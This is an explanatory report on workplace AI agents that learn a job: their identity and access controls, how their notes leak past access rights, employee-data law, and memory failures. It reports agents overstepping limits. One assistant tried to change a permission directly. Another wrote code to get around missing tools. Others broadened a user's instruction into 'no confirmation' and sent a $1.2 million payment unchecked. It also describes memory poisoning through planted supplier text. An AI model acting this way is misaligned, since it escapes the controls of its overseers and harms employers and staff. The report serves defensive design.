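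People now commonly share their passwords with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity. If the clerk does this, the log will show that her account approved a £6,200 invoice. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log can't show whether the employee or the agent did it. A better method is OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without knowing their password. The program receives a token, a digital pass that specifies what the program may do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a developer of such systems, recommends an extension called Token Exchange, which records both the person and the agent.

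Even well-recorded delegation can give an agent too much access. The clerk may be able to change suppliers' bank details, which an agent doesn't need to do while it learns to match invoices to orders. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

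A background service doesn't borrow anyone's rights, but it would struggle to learn customs. It could find the eleven invoices in the ledger, but without a mailbox or chat account it has no easy way to ask the clerk about them. A full agent identity suits self-onboarding better, because the agent can ask questions, follow a team's discussions and work overnight under its own name. But the agent may be able to open files that the person asking it a question can't. When someone gets a trusted program to use its rights for them, security specialists call it the confused deputy problem.

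### One design, separate access

Microsoft tries to limit this risk by separating what a type of agent can do from what each instance of it may see. A developer publishes a "blueprint" containing the agent's purpose, instructions, tools and technical limits. Each team can then "hire" an instance with its own identity, user account and access, and a manager who is accountable for it. For example, a blueprint might include a tool for reading files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but an instance can open a team's site only if that instance has been given access to it.

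Baeke (2026), in *Autopilots*, a blog post that uses Microsoft's earlier name for these agents, describes building one called DocHelper, which summarises documents that people email to it. The process had four steps:

1. The developer builds the agent, and Microsoft's software creates the blueprint.
2. The developer publishes it, which sends administrators a request listing the permissions it wants, such as reading its own mail.
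3. An administrator approves the permissions and decides who may hire the agent.
4. An employee hires an instance, names it and becomes its manager. The manager then gives it access to particular sites and groups, as for a new colleague.

In the accounts office, the supervisor might give the agent access to the invoice folder but not to payroll. Another instance in the purchasing department would have the same instructions and tools but no access to the invoices, and it would have to learn purchasing's customs for itself. If the firm copied the first agent's notes into the blueprint so that every team could benefit, it would also give every team information from the finance files.

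Under this design, the manager decides how much access is enough. A manager knows the work but may not know everything in a shared folder. Colleagues can also accidentally give the agent access. Microsoft warns that copying an agent into an email gives it the full thread and its attachments, and that an agent can open a shared file or folder until somebody revokes its access. A clerk who copies in the agent to ask about one invoice may show it a discussion of someone's pay further down the thread.

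These agents were still in preview when Baeke built DocHelper, so little is known about how well managers do this job. It could become a large one, since organisations registered more than 50 million agents of various kinds in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing them, between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November, according to Microsoft (2026).

### How notes get around access rights

Access rights on a file don't automatically cover the notes an agent writes about it. Suppose an agent writes, "The haulier's invoices need only one approval until March, when its contract ends." It learned about the exemption from the approvals folder, which 30 people can read, and about the end date from the contracts folder, which only 12 people can read. If a clerk who can't read the contracts folder asks why the haulier's invoices get one approval, and the agent shows her the whole note, she learns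 when the contract ends. Microsoft describes this gap in its own products: "Sensitivity labels protect files but not summaries."

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory agent that learns one scientist's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first scientist's unpublished research. The agent had saved whatever improved its work and had no way to mark which parts were sensitive.

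Delegated access doesn't solve this problem. It keeps each session within one person's rights, but a shared memory combines what the agent read for the clerk with what it read for the director. According to Baeke, agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's simpler tool for making them, have one shared memory for everyone they work with.

A common defence is to check permissions before any text reaches the model. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend filtering search results by the user's existing permissions, because someone can get a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt. This works for the original files, but it works for notes only if the software also has a record of who may read each note.

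The strict answer is that a person may read a note only if they may read every source behind it. In set notation, where ∩ means "people who are in both groups":

Readers of the note = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ … ∩ readers of source *n*

If 12 people can read the contracts folder, 30 can read the approvals folder and 5 can read both, only those 5 may see the note. The other 25 people who can read the approvals folder can't see it, although they were entitled to know about the exemption. They quite possibly include the clerk who first explained the custom.

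Each additional source can only shrink the group of people allowed to read a note. Suppose a firm has 40 employees, half of them can read any given folder, and access to one folder is unrelated to access to another. A note based on one folder has 20 readers on average, a note based on three has 5, and a note based on five has about one. In practice, the number would fall more slowly because a team usually shares most of its folders. But agents are often supposed to combine information. If an agent merges similar lessons, as IBM's system does, then under the strict rule only people who could read the sources of all the original lessons could read the merged one.

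Tracking sources loosely makes the loss much worse. If the software gives everything in a session the strictest label of anything the agent has read, one secret file read in the morning makes the whole day's notes secret. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, labels each memory separately because labeling whole sessions would leave most of an agent's memory unusable.

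The agent in the accounts office could go further and split its note, showing the exemption to the 30 people who can read the approvals folder and the contract's end date to the 12 who can read the contracts folder. This works when the facts are useful separately, but not for a conclusion that depends on both, such as a warning that the exemption will soon be out of date.

A firm can also keep notes private and let a person decide which ones to share. *AgentKernel* makes memory private by default and requires explicit permission for sharing, for instance through an export that a human approves. In the haulier's case, the supervisor could add the exemption to the written policy. All 30 readers of the approvals folder would then get it from an authorised source, and the agent could cite the policy instead of its note. This takes some of her time, but she has to confirm the exemption anyway.

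When a summary would be risky, the agent can provide a link instead. Microsoft's Copilot assistant does this for certain protected files that a user may view but not copy from. The user then opens the file elsewhere if they have permission. This makes the agent less helpful, but the file's own access check still applies.

Some Microsoft agents can also pass on a sensitivity label from their SharePoint sources to their answers, according to Microsoft's guidance on managing agents. This may not restrict access enough, because both folders in the example could be labeled "Confidential", and a summary with the same label wouldn't necessarily be limited to the five people who can read both.

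An agent can share information inappropriately even when its reader lists are correct. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws on an approach to privacy in which information should be shared only if the recipient has permission and sharing it is appropriate in the context. The supervisor may be entitled to read a clerk's sick notes, but the agent still shouldn't mention them when she asks why an invoice is late.

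### Can agents keep information from the wrong people?

*GateMem* (2026) tests this with assistants that serve many people from one shared memory. It has 91 simulated episodes in medical, office, education and household settings. In the medical setting, for example, a relative may be told when an appointment is but not the test results. An office episode averages 18 people and about 240 messages or events, during which facts and permissions change and people ask the assistant to forget things.

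The benchmark asks 2,218 questions. Some come from people entitled to the answer, others from people who aren't, and the rest try to recover deleted information. The overall score multiplies three results:

Score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

Here *U* is the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers properly, *A* is the share of restricted questions on which it leaks something or fails to hold back, and *F* is the share of questions about deleted information that it handles wrongly. An assistant with *U* = 0.9, *A* = 0.2 and *F* = 0.25 would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. Because the formula multiplies the results, an assistant can't get a high score by refusing every question or by sharing everything with everyone.

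None of the six ways of managing memory, each tested with six models, did well on all three measures. Putting the entire history in the prompt often gave the best overall score but used a lot of text. Methods that searched the history or kept a separate memory used less text in some settings, but they still revealed restricted or deleted information.

The strongest models in the test were GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and newer ones would probably leak less. The models were also given the asker's identity and the access policy, so they had enough information to refuse. The results are a good reason not to rely on a model to withhold information, but they don't show how well an agent would do if ordinary code removed forbidden notes before they reached the model.

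*GateMem* also tests only what an assistant reveals, but an agent with tools might try to open things it shouldn't. The evidence on this is more anecdotal. The developer who wrote the opinion piece in Biometric Update was testing an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten password to gain more. A milder case was the agent in Bechard and colleagues' tests that wrote its own code to get around its missing tools.

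### Adding access in stages

A firm can apply least privilege without knowing in advance what a task needs if it starts the agent with little access and adds more as the work shows a need. In the accounts office, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it can't do yet |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open the invoice mailbox, past invoices, the approval policy and the business rules; ask staff questions; save notes | Change a record or email anyone outside the firm |
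| Drafting | Prepare entries and approvals for the clerk to submit | Submit them itself |
| Acting | Process routine invoices under £500 | Approve larger invoices or change bank details |

Starting an agent with read-only access keeps its early mistakes out of the ledger, but it doesn't protect secrets, since the agent can repeat what it has read. The ban on outside email helps prevent such leaks. The specialists quoted by Help Net Security say that risk is greatest when one agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An invoice agent that replies to suppliers has all three, but it has little need to write to them while it is reading widely to learn.

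Suppose the agent now wants to look for a written exemption in the contracts folder. The Biometric Update piece describes a procedure for confirming a single request, and the office could adapt it for this purpose:

1. The agent asks to read the haulier's contract for two days. It gives its reason: eleven large invoices had one approval, and it is looking for an exemption.
2. The software checks whether the firm's policy allows the agent to make such a request.
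3. The owner of the folder sees exactly what the agent would be able to open. If the owner agrees, they confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a security key.
4. The software issues a token for that contract and for reading only, and records the agent, the owner, the reason and the expiry time.
5. After two days the token stops working. If the agent never used it, it expires all the same.

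Because the agent has stated its reason, the folder's owner may also be able to reply that the contract contains no exemption, and then the agent doesn't need to open the file.

Expiry matters because permissions tend to accumulate. Kovalsky calls this "authority drift" in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. An agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, or somebody gives it broad access to solve an immediate problem and never reviews that access. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for Netskope, which sells security software, but the theft shows that leaving broad access in place is dangerous.

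However, an expired token doesn't remove what the agent wrote down while it had access. When access ends, somebody should decide whether to delete those notes or limit who can read them. Given the failures on *GateMem*, deleting the notes would be safer than telling the agent to forget them.

Permission requests also take up people's attention. If the agent asked about every invoice, the supervisor would get 40 requests a day and might soon approve them without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. The office could avoid most of the requests by approving access to a group of related files at once for a short period. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance.

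An agent shouldn't be able to widen its own rights at any stage. It shouldn't edit permission settings, approve its own requests, use another account's password or start a second agent with more access than it has. The firm has to enforce these limits in the accounts and systems, not just in the agent's prompt or list of tools.

For example, the Singapore automation company Dayos uses an agent to handle internal IT requests and sorts them by how harmful and reversible a mistake would be. The agent resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes. The case study appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator. It reports that Dayos saved $121,000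 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system, but not how often the agent made mistakes.

### What official guidance and standards cover

The Singapore framework recommends most of the same controls. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to the person, department or supervising agent responsible for it. It should have narrow rights that last for a limited time or session and that it can't transfer, with an explicit way to request more. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The clerk therefore couldn't give the agent access to the contracts folder, even if she thought it would help.

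In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes its advice to limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". That is a reasonable goal for the end of a self-onboarding agent's learning period, but nobody can specify exactly what the agent will need on its first day. Many firms also lack the means to enforce such limits. Zuplo cites a survey by the security company Kiteworks in which 63% of organisations couldn't restrict agents to a particular purpose and 60% couldn't quickly shut down one that misbehaved. Both companies sell products in this area, so the figures may be too high.

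After its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, NIST published ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and colleagues (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the principles include minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are higher, and a record of actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to demonstrate working systems and then publish a practical guide.

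Some of the technical parts already exist. The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation, following a draft of version 2.1, according to Booth and colleagues. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often broad, such as permission to read all of a user's files. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can specify one action on one resource, which is what the agent needs for the haulier's contract. The protocol also lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. It includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, because an agent could use it to collect passwords.

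These standards work best when one agent acts for one person. IMDA says current systems have difficulty with agents that serve several people with different permissions, or that create other agents to help them. The accounts office's agent would serve the clerk, the supervisor and the finance director from its first day. OAuth can stop it from opening the contracts folder for the clerk, but can't stop it from sharing a note it wrote about the contract while working for the director. To protect that note, the office has to keep it in a store that checks who is asking.

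## May an employer let an agent learn from its staff?

The records an agent learns a job from also describe the people who do it. The haulier's eleven invoices show that large invoices go through with one approval, but also that a particular clerk skipped the supervisor eleven times, and on which dates. An employer can often let an agent learn from such records, but in the European Union it needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, and in some countries the agreement of staff representatives as well. The requirements are much lighter in most of the United States.

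| Record | What the agent can learn | What it shows about the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | How to match an invoice to an order | How fast she works and when she stops |
| Chat messages | Why the haulier is exempt | What she thinks of her colleagues |
| Edits to the agent's drafts | How to write to suppliers | Which mistakes she misses |
| Corrections in the ledger | Which cost code is right | How often she first chose the wrong one |

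Employers already use AI to judge staff from this kind of material. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports that the British firm's system checks more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail score. One worker told the Guardian, "You are being watched." The Co-op replied that it didn't recognise the criticism and that the tool supports staff and makes no decisions. The same recordings could teach an agent to answer questions about wills, so an employee who accepts one use has good reason to ask about the other.

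### Meta records its staff

The best-documented case of recording staff to train agents is Meta's Model Capability Initiative. Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 21 April that Meta was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train its models to perform simple actions better, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. The accounts office wants notes about its own invoices instead, but both involve watching people work.

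According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the software ran on a list of approved applications that included Gmail and Google Chat. When staff asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said they couldn't on a company laptop. Meta said it would protect sensitive content and use the data only for training AI, not for evaluating performance.

Staff put up flyers in May and circulated a petition. Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US* reports that several workers feared they were training agents to replace them. Meta was about to lay off around 8,000 people, nearly 10% of its workforce. The recording had begun a month earlier, so it is unlikely to have caused the layoffs, but the timing made the fear understandable. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports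 that in June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption.

Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that people throughout the company could open the collected data. Internal documentation listed private conversations and "people & performance data" among the affected records, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and suspended the programme. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Bosworth acknowledged it had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

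By September, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition and the programme was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned. It is unclear what Meta gained. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* says that a manager told staff in July that the latest models hadn't been trained on the data, while Bosworth said the same month that it had been more useful than expected.

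### Copies of colleagues, and records for sale

On 30 March 2026, a Chinese developer using the name "titanwings" published colleague.skill, free software that turns a departing colleague's chat logs, documents, emails and screenshots into a skill file. City News Service reports that it is meant to copy the person's personality and ways of avoiding blame as well as their technical knowledge. According to the project's page, *colleague.skill*, the user also supplies a subjective description of the person. The project is at least partly a joke, and its slogan promises "cyber-immortality". Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes how it spread as a meme among young Chinese workers worried about their jobs.

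It also spread beyond the joke. City News Service describes an employee in Shandong province whose AI clone stayed after she left. *When workers become ‘skills’* (Qian and Yu, 2026) discusses a similar project named after Zhang Xuefeng, a university admissions consultant, which appeared shortly after his death. Qian and Yu see a gap in AI governance. None of these sources measures how well a copy does the original person's job. The accounts office wouldn't need a copy of its clerk, because the two lines about the haulier contain nothing about the clerk's personality.

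Companies have also begun to sell such records. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that brokers make six-figure offers, sometimes giving companies 48 hours to decide, and that employees may get no share. Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026, left about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. Google proposed to buy internal data from the airline for $10 million. On 8 October, more than 120 US lawmakers asked both companies to protect former employees' privacy. Google replied that it wasn't seeking personal information and that an independent third party would remove or de-identify it.

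### Data protection in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a record of a clerk's work. An employer must state why it is collecting the data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose, a principle called purpose limitation. It may collect only the data it needs for the stated purpose. An employee's consent is usually a weak legal basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Many firms rely instead on a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the staff's interests do not outweigh it.

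If the accounts office had a branch in Germany, it might proceed like this:

1. The firm writes down its purpose, "to learn how this office processes invoices", and rules out performance reviews.
2. It considers less intrusive methods. If old invoices and ten questions to the clerk would teach the agent enough, the firm will struggle to justify recording her screen all day.
3. It carries out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the safeguards. Systematic monitoring of employees will usually require one.
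4. It negotiates with the works council, if there is one.
5. It tells the clerk what the agent will collect, why, and for how long. She can ask for a copy of her data, and can object if the firm relies on a legitimate interest.
6. It deletes the recordings once somebody has tested the resulting skill.

If a manager used the recordings six months later to find out who is slowest, that would probably breach purpose limitation, even though the firm made the recordings lawfully.

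### The works council's say

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, though many small firms have none. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing one.

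German courts read "designed to" broadly, so a device falls under the rule if it can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. An agent that records which clerk corrected which invoice would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council may bring in an expert when it has to assess an AI system, normally at the employer's expense.

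The right has limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a firm from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts through a browser, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. A self-onboarding agent is different because the firm keeps the agent's notes and logs. A works council also can't waive data protection law, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that an agreement between an employer and a works council must comply with the GDPR.

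An agreement for the accounts office might let the agent read invoices and shared mailboxes but not private chats. It might also prevent managers from searching the agent's notes by employee and give the clerk the right to correct what the agent writes about her work.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, a guide by the staff union Union Syndicale, lists hiring, evaluation, task allocation, promotion and termination among the high-risk uses. Task allocation counts when the system bases it on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that learns only to process invoices probably isn't high-risk, because the firm doesn't intend it to judge anyone.

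| What the agent does | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Learns invoice procedures from staff | Not high-risk |
| Sends difficult invoices to whoever has worked fastest | High-risk |
| Reports each clerk's error rate to the supervisor | High-risk |
| Recommends whom to promote or dismiss | High-risk |
| Infers from a clerk's face or voice on calls that she is angry or stressed | Banned, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |

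Changing an agent's use can change its legal status. If the accounts office bought an agent for invoices and then had it rank the clerks, the office could take on the duties of a provider (the company that puts a system on the market), which are much heavier than a customer's. The original supplier would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

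Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Employers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For the agent that reports error rates, this would mean choosing someone who can question a figure and stop the report.

However, these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for employment and other stand-alone uses. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Private firms' systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is debatable whether a self-onboarding agent that has rewritten its own skills has changed its design significantly.

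Some of employers' duties apply before 2027. The AI Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place, according to the European Commission's *Recital 92*. The GDPR also still applies. The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, but it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not from written messages. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendment clarified that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

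### The American contrast

No general US federal law stops an employer from recording work on its own computers, and employers commonly rely on notice or consent. The National Law Review article *California’s New Workplace Surveillance Law* lists Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Maine and Connecticut as states with electronic monitoring laws.

California went further on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed several workplace bills. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, one will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect data from employees' nervous systems, starting in January 2027. Under a second, from July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying information or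 other evidence. The employer must also notify the employee in writing, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used. A third requires employers to state in layoff notices which job functions they are automating.

These laws restrict certain inferences and decisions but, unlike German law, don't require staff representatives to agree before an agent starts learning. A Californian accounts office could still record the clerk so that an agent can write a skill, subject to the state's general privacy law if the firm is large enough. If the skill then led to her dismissal as part of a mass layoff, the firm would have to mention the automation in the layoff notice.

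### Who may claim the know-how?

The employer can argue that it paid for the work and generally owns the documents that staff produce. It also has legitimate reasons to record what they know. If only one clerk knows about the haulier, the whole office has a problem when she goes on holiday, and an auditor will want a record of any exemption from a financial control. Firms have also long asked departing employees to train their successors.

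The workers' argument is that their skills determine their wages. Suppose losing the clerk would cost the office £6,000 in mistakes and training. The firm would be better off paying her up to £6,000 extra than letting her leave. If the agent's notes reduce that cost to £1,000, she loses up to £5,000 of bargaining power, even though she is just as good at her job. A human successor could also leave for better pay, whereas the firm can keep what the agent has learned and copy it to every branch at almost no cost.

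Existing law only partly settles this dispute. English courts distinguish an employer's trade secrets from the general skill and knowledge a worker acquires on the job, which the worker may use for the next employer. EU trade secrets law protects workers in a similar way. These rules let the clerk take her skill with her, but they don't stop the firm from keeping a copy of it.

The employer's claim seems strongest for facts about the business, such as the haulier's exemption, which the clerk knows but didn't create. It is weaker for her judgement, such as how she calms an angry supplier, and weaker still for her personality. Selling her records to an AI developer is harder to defend than using them in the same office. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told Business Insider that whether employees' consent to data collection covers a later sale is an "ethically gray area".

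Employees can reasonably worry about being replaced even where nobody can show that a recording led to someone losing a job. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth's memo announcing Meta's programme described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. An employer could respond by promising not to dismiss people because of what an agent learned from them, or by paying them for teaching it. A works council could put either commitment into an agreement, which would be much harder to withdraw than a promise in a staff memo.

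### Do people hold back?

Staff who distrust the agent can withhold information from it. Mint reports that some Meta employees delayed installing the software and ignored repeated reminders. That shows resistance to the recording, but not whether people also changed what they wrote. No published study appears to have measured whether staff withhold knowledge from a workplace agent or word their messages differently because it reads them.

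Older research on human observers suggests that staff might work differently when an agent records them. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a large mobile phone factory in China, where workers had found better ways of doing their jobs but hid them when managers were watching. In a field experiment, putting curtains around some production lines raised their output. Factory work differs from office work, and the observers were people, but recording staff to learn their customs could have a similar effect. The clerk might follow the written policy and send the haulier's invoice to the supervisor while being recorded, and the agent would learn that policy rather than the clerk's usual practice.

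Staff may also move their conversations off work devices. The blogger onlinesafety, in *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, advises employees to assume that their company can see anything they do on a work device and may share it. If the clerk discussed the haulier on her own phone instead, the agent would miss the explanation even with access to all of the office's chat. The agent would give her more reason to cooperate if it asked her directly and let her correct its note before saving it, and the recording would then be unnecessary.

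## What goes wrong when an agent learns in a live workplace?

An agent that has learned a wrong rule repeats the error whenever the rule applies, until somebody removes it, whereas a clerk who forgets a second approval makes one wrong payment. Suppose the agent in the accounts office hears about the haulier's exemption and writes "haulage firms: one approval is enough". If 2 of the 40 invoices that arrive each day are large ones from other haulage firms, and nobody notices the problem for 15 working days, 30 invoices will go through without the second approval they need.

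Wrong payments = invoices per day × share affected × working days until discovery = 40 × 0.05 × 15 = 30

If the firm had copied the note to four other offices of the same size, there would be 150 wrong payments. Deleting the note prevents new errors, but someone still has to find the wrong payments already made and any other notes the agent based on the deleted one.

Agents don't reliably notice such errors themselves. In the virtual-island experiment in *Is this machine playing?*, one agent's memory file contained a false note that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group. When the researchers erased the note, its score for the tallest tower rose significantly. An agent that thinks placing doesn't work presumably stops trying it, so it never sees evidence that the note is wrong.

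### One case becomes a rule

An agent can learn something true but leave out the condition under which it holds. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this with small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. Five models wrote 599 such notes, 93% of which gave the agent broader permission than the user had given. In one, the agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

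The researchers then put the notes into new sessions with simulated tasks that had much higher stakes. Each task contained a problem that the agent would find if it checked. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of attempts and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agents also skipped safety checks that they could have run without bothering anyone.

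The basic error is a difference between two sets of situations:

Overreach = situations the note covers − situations the original instruction covered

If 5% of later cases fall into this gap, an agent that follows the note exactly will get them wrong, as in the accounts office. An agent can also apply an accurate record to cases it doesn't cover. When Liang and colleagues gave the two models the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of attempts.

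These rates are probably higher than they would be in an office. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out the problem, and the harness always put the note in the prompt. An agent in an office might have hundreds of notes and not retrieve that one.

Agents may also misunderstand why something failed. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) examined agents that learned only from failed attempts. These agents often blamed the wrong cause or counted a failed step as a success, then saved the mistaken explanation as a lesson. Stronger models generally made fewer of these errors.

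An agent that revises its memory can also drop the conditions under which a good note applies. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite its lessons after every puzzle and gave it the correct solution each time. On 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. On a smaller set, lessons that the model wrote in a single pass over all the puzzles did no harm. The damage therefore came from the repeated rewriting, which merged unrelated puzzles and removed the details of when each lesson applied.

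Newer models show a milder version of this. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68% by the 400th step. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started. Keeping the original records worked about as well as most methods that condensed them. In the accounts office, a few rounds of condensing could turn "this haulier, confirmed by the supervisor" into "trusted suppliers".

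### Rules that have changed

A note that is correct when the agent writes it can also be wrong six months later. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses the term "skill drift" for a skill that silently becomes wrong as its environment changes.

Some changes cancel a rule without mentioning it. Suppose the finance director emails everyone that the bank now requires two signatures on every transfer above £5,000. The email doesn't mention hauliers, but it ends their exemption. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 such scenarios from everyday life. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model whether the old fact still held, then asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and then asked for help with a task that depended on the new fact, such as planning a commute. The best model got 55.2% of the answers right. Models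 often accepted an outdated assumption in the question, which is a problem if a clerk asks the agent to "pay the haulier on one approval as usual".

Even when a change is explicit, a system can overwrite the old fact only if it recognises that the new statement is about the same thing, according to *StaleBench* (2026). That is harder when notes use different names for it, such as "approval limit" and "the five-grand rule". *StaleBench* also found that Graphiti, a memory system, marks outdated facts as invalid but doesn't use these marks in its default search.

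An agent that sees both the old value and the current one may still use the old one. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this at PayPal with four small models from the Qwen3 family. When the models had only an outdated note, they acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. When they could also see the current value from an authoritative source, the three larger models ignored the outdated note if it was presented plainly. But the largest model followed the note every time in the most misleading version of the test, which made the note look newer than the current value. Dating the note just one day later than the current value sharply increased errors, though labelling it as a note removed this effect.

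This could easily happen by accident. If the agent tidies its notes every Friday and saves them with that day's date, a note with the old £5,000 limit will look newer than the finance director's email from Tuesday. Notes should therefore carry the date of the evidence as well as the date of the last edit. Hu and Ramachandran got nearly perfect results from all four models by settling the conflict before the values reached the model.

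An outdated procedure doesn't always do harm. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a shopping procedure that no longer suited the task, for instance because it ignored a new discount for buying two items together. In 32 trials, the model never made the error that the old procedure would have caused. The study is tiny, and each prompt stated all the current facts clearly, but the result is consistent with the argument for looking up the current limit before each approval.

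### Text planted by outsiders

An agent in an accounts office reads a lot of text written by outsiders. If a supplier claims on an invoice to be exempt from second approvals, and the agent saves this as a fact, the supplier has set one of the agent's rules. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. It is worse than a malicious instruction that affects a single task, because it continues to influence the agent after the original message is gone. By then, the saved note may not show whether it came from the supplier or the supervisor.

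Earlier studies that Liang and colleagues review show that attackers can do this without access to the memory itself. In one, attackers made the agent store malicious records by sending it ordinary requests. None of these studies measures how often this happens to companies.

Agents are also poor at spotting dangers in the tools they adopt. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused 7.3% of the time. When the prompt told the models to assess safety first, two of them refused about 69% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but the effect of the safety prompt shows that an agent may miss a danger partly because it wasn't told to check for one.

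An office can reduce the risk by recording the source of every note and never accepting an outsider's message as evidence for a rule. The agent could still save the supplier's claim as "the supplier says it is exempt" and ask the supervisor whether that is true.

### Losing caution

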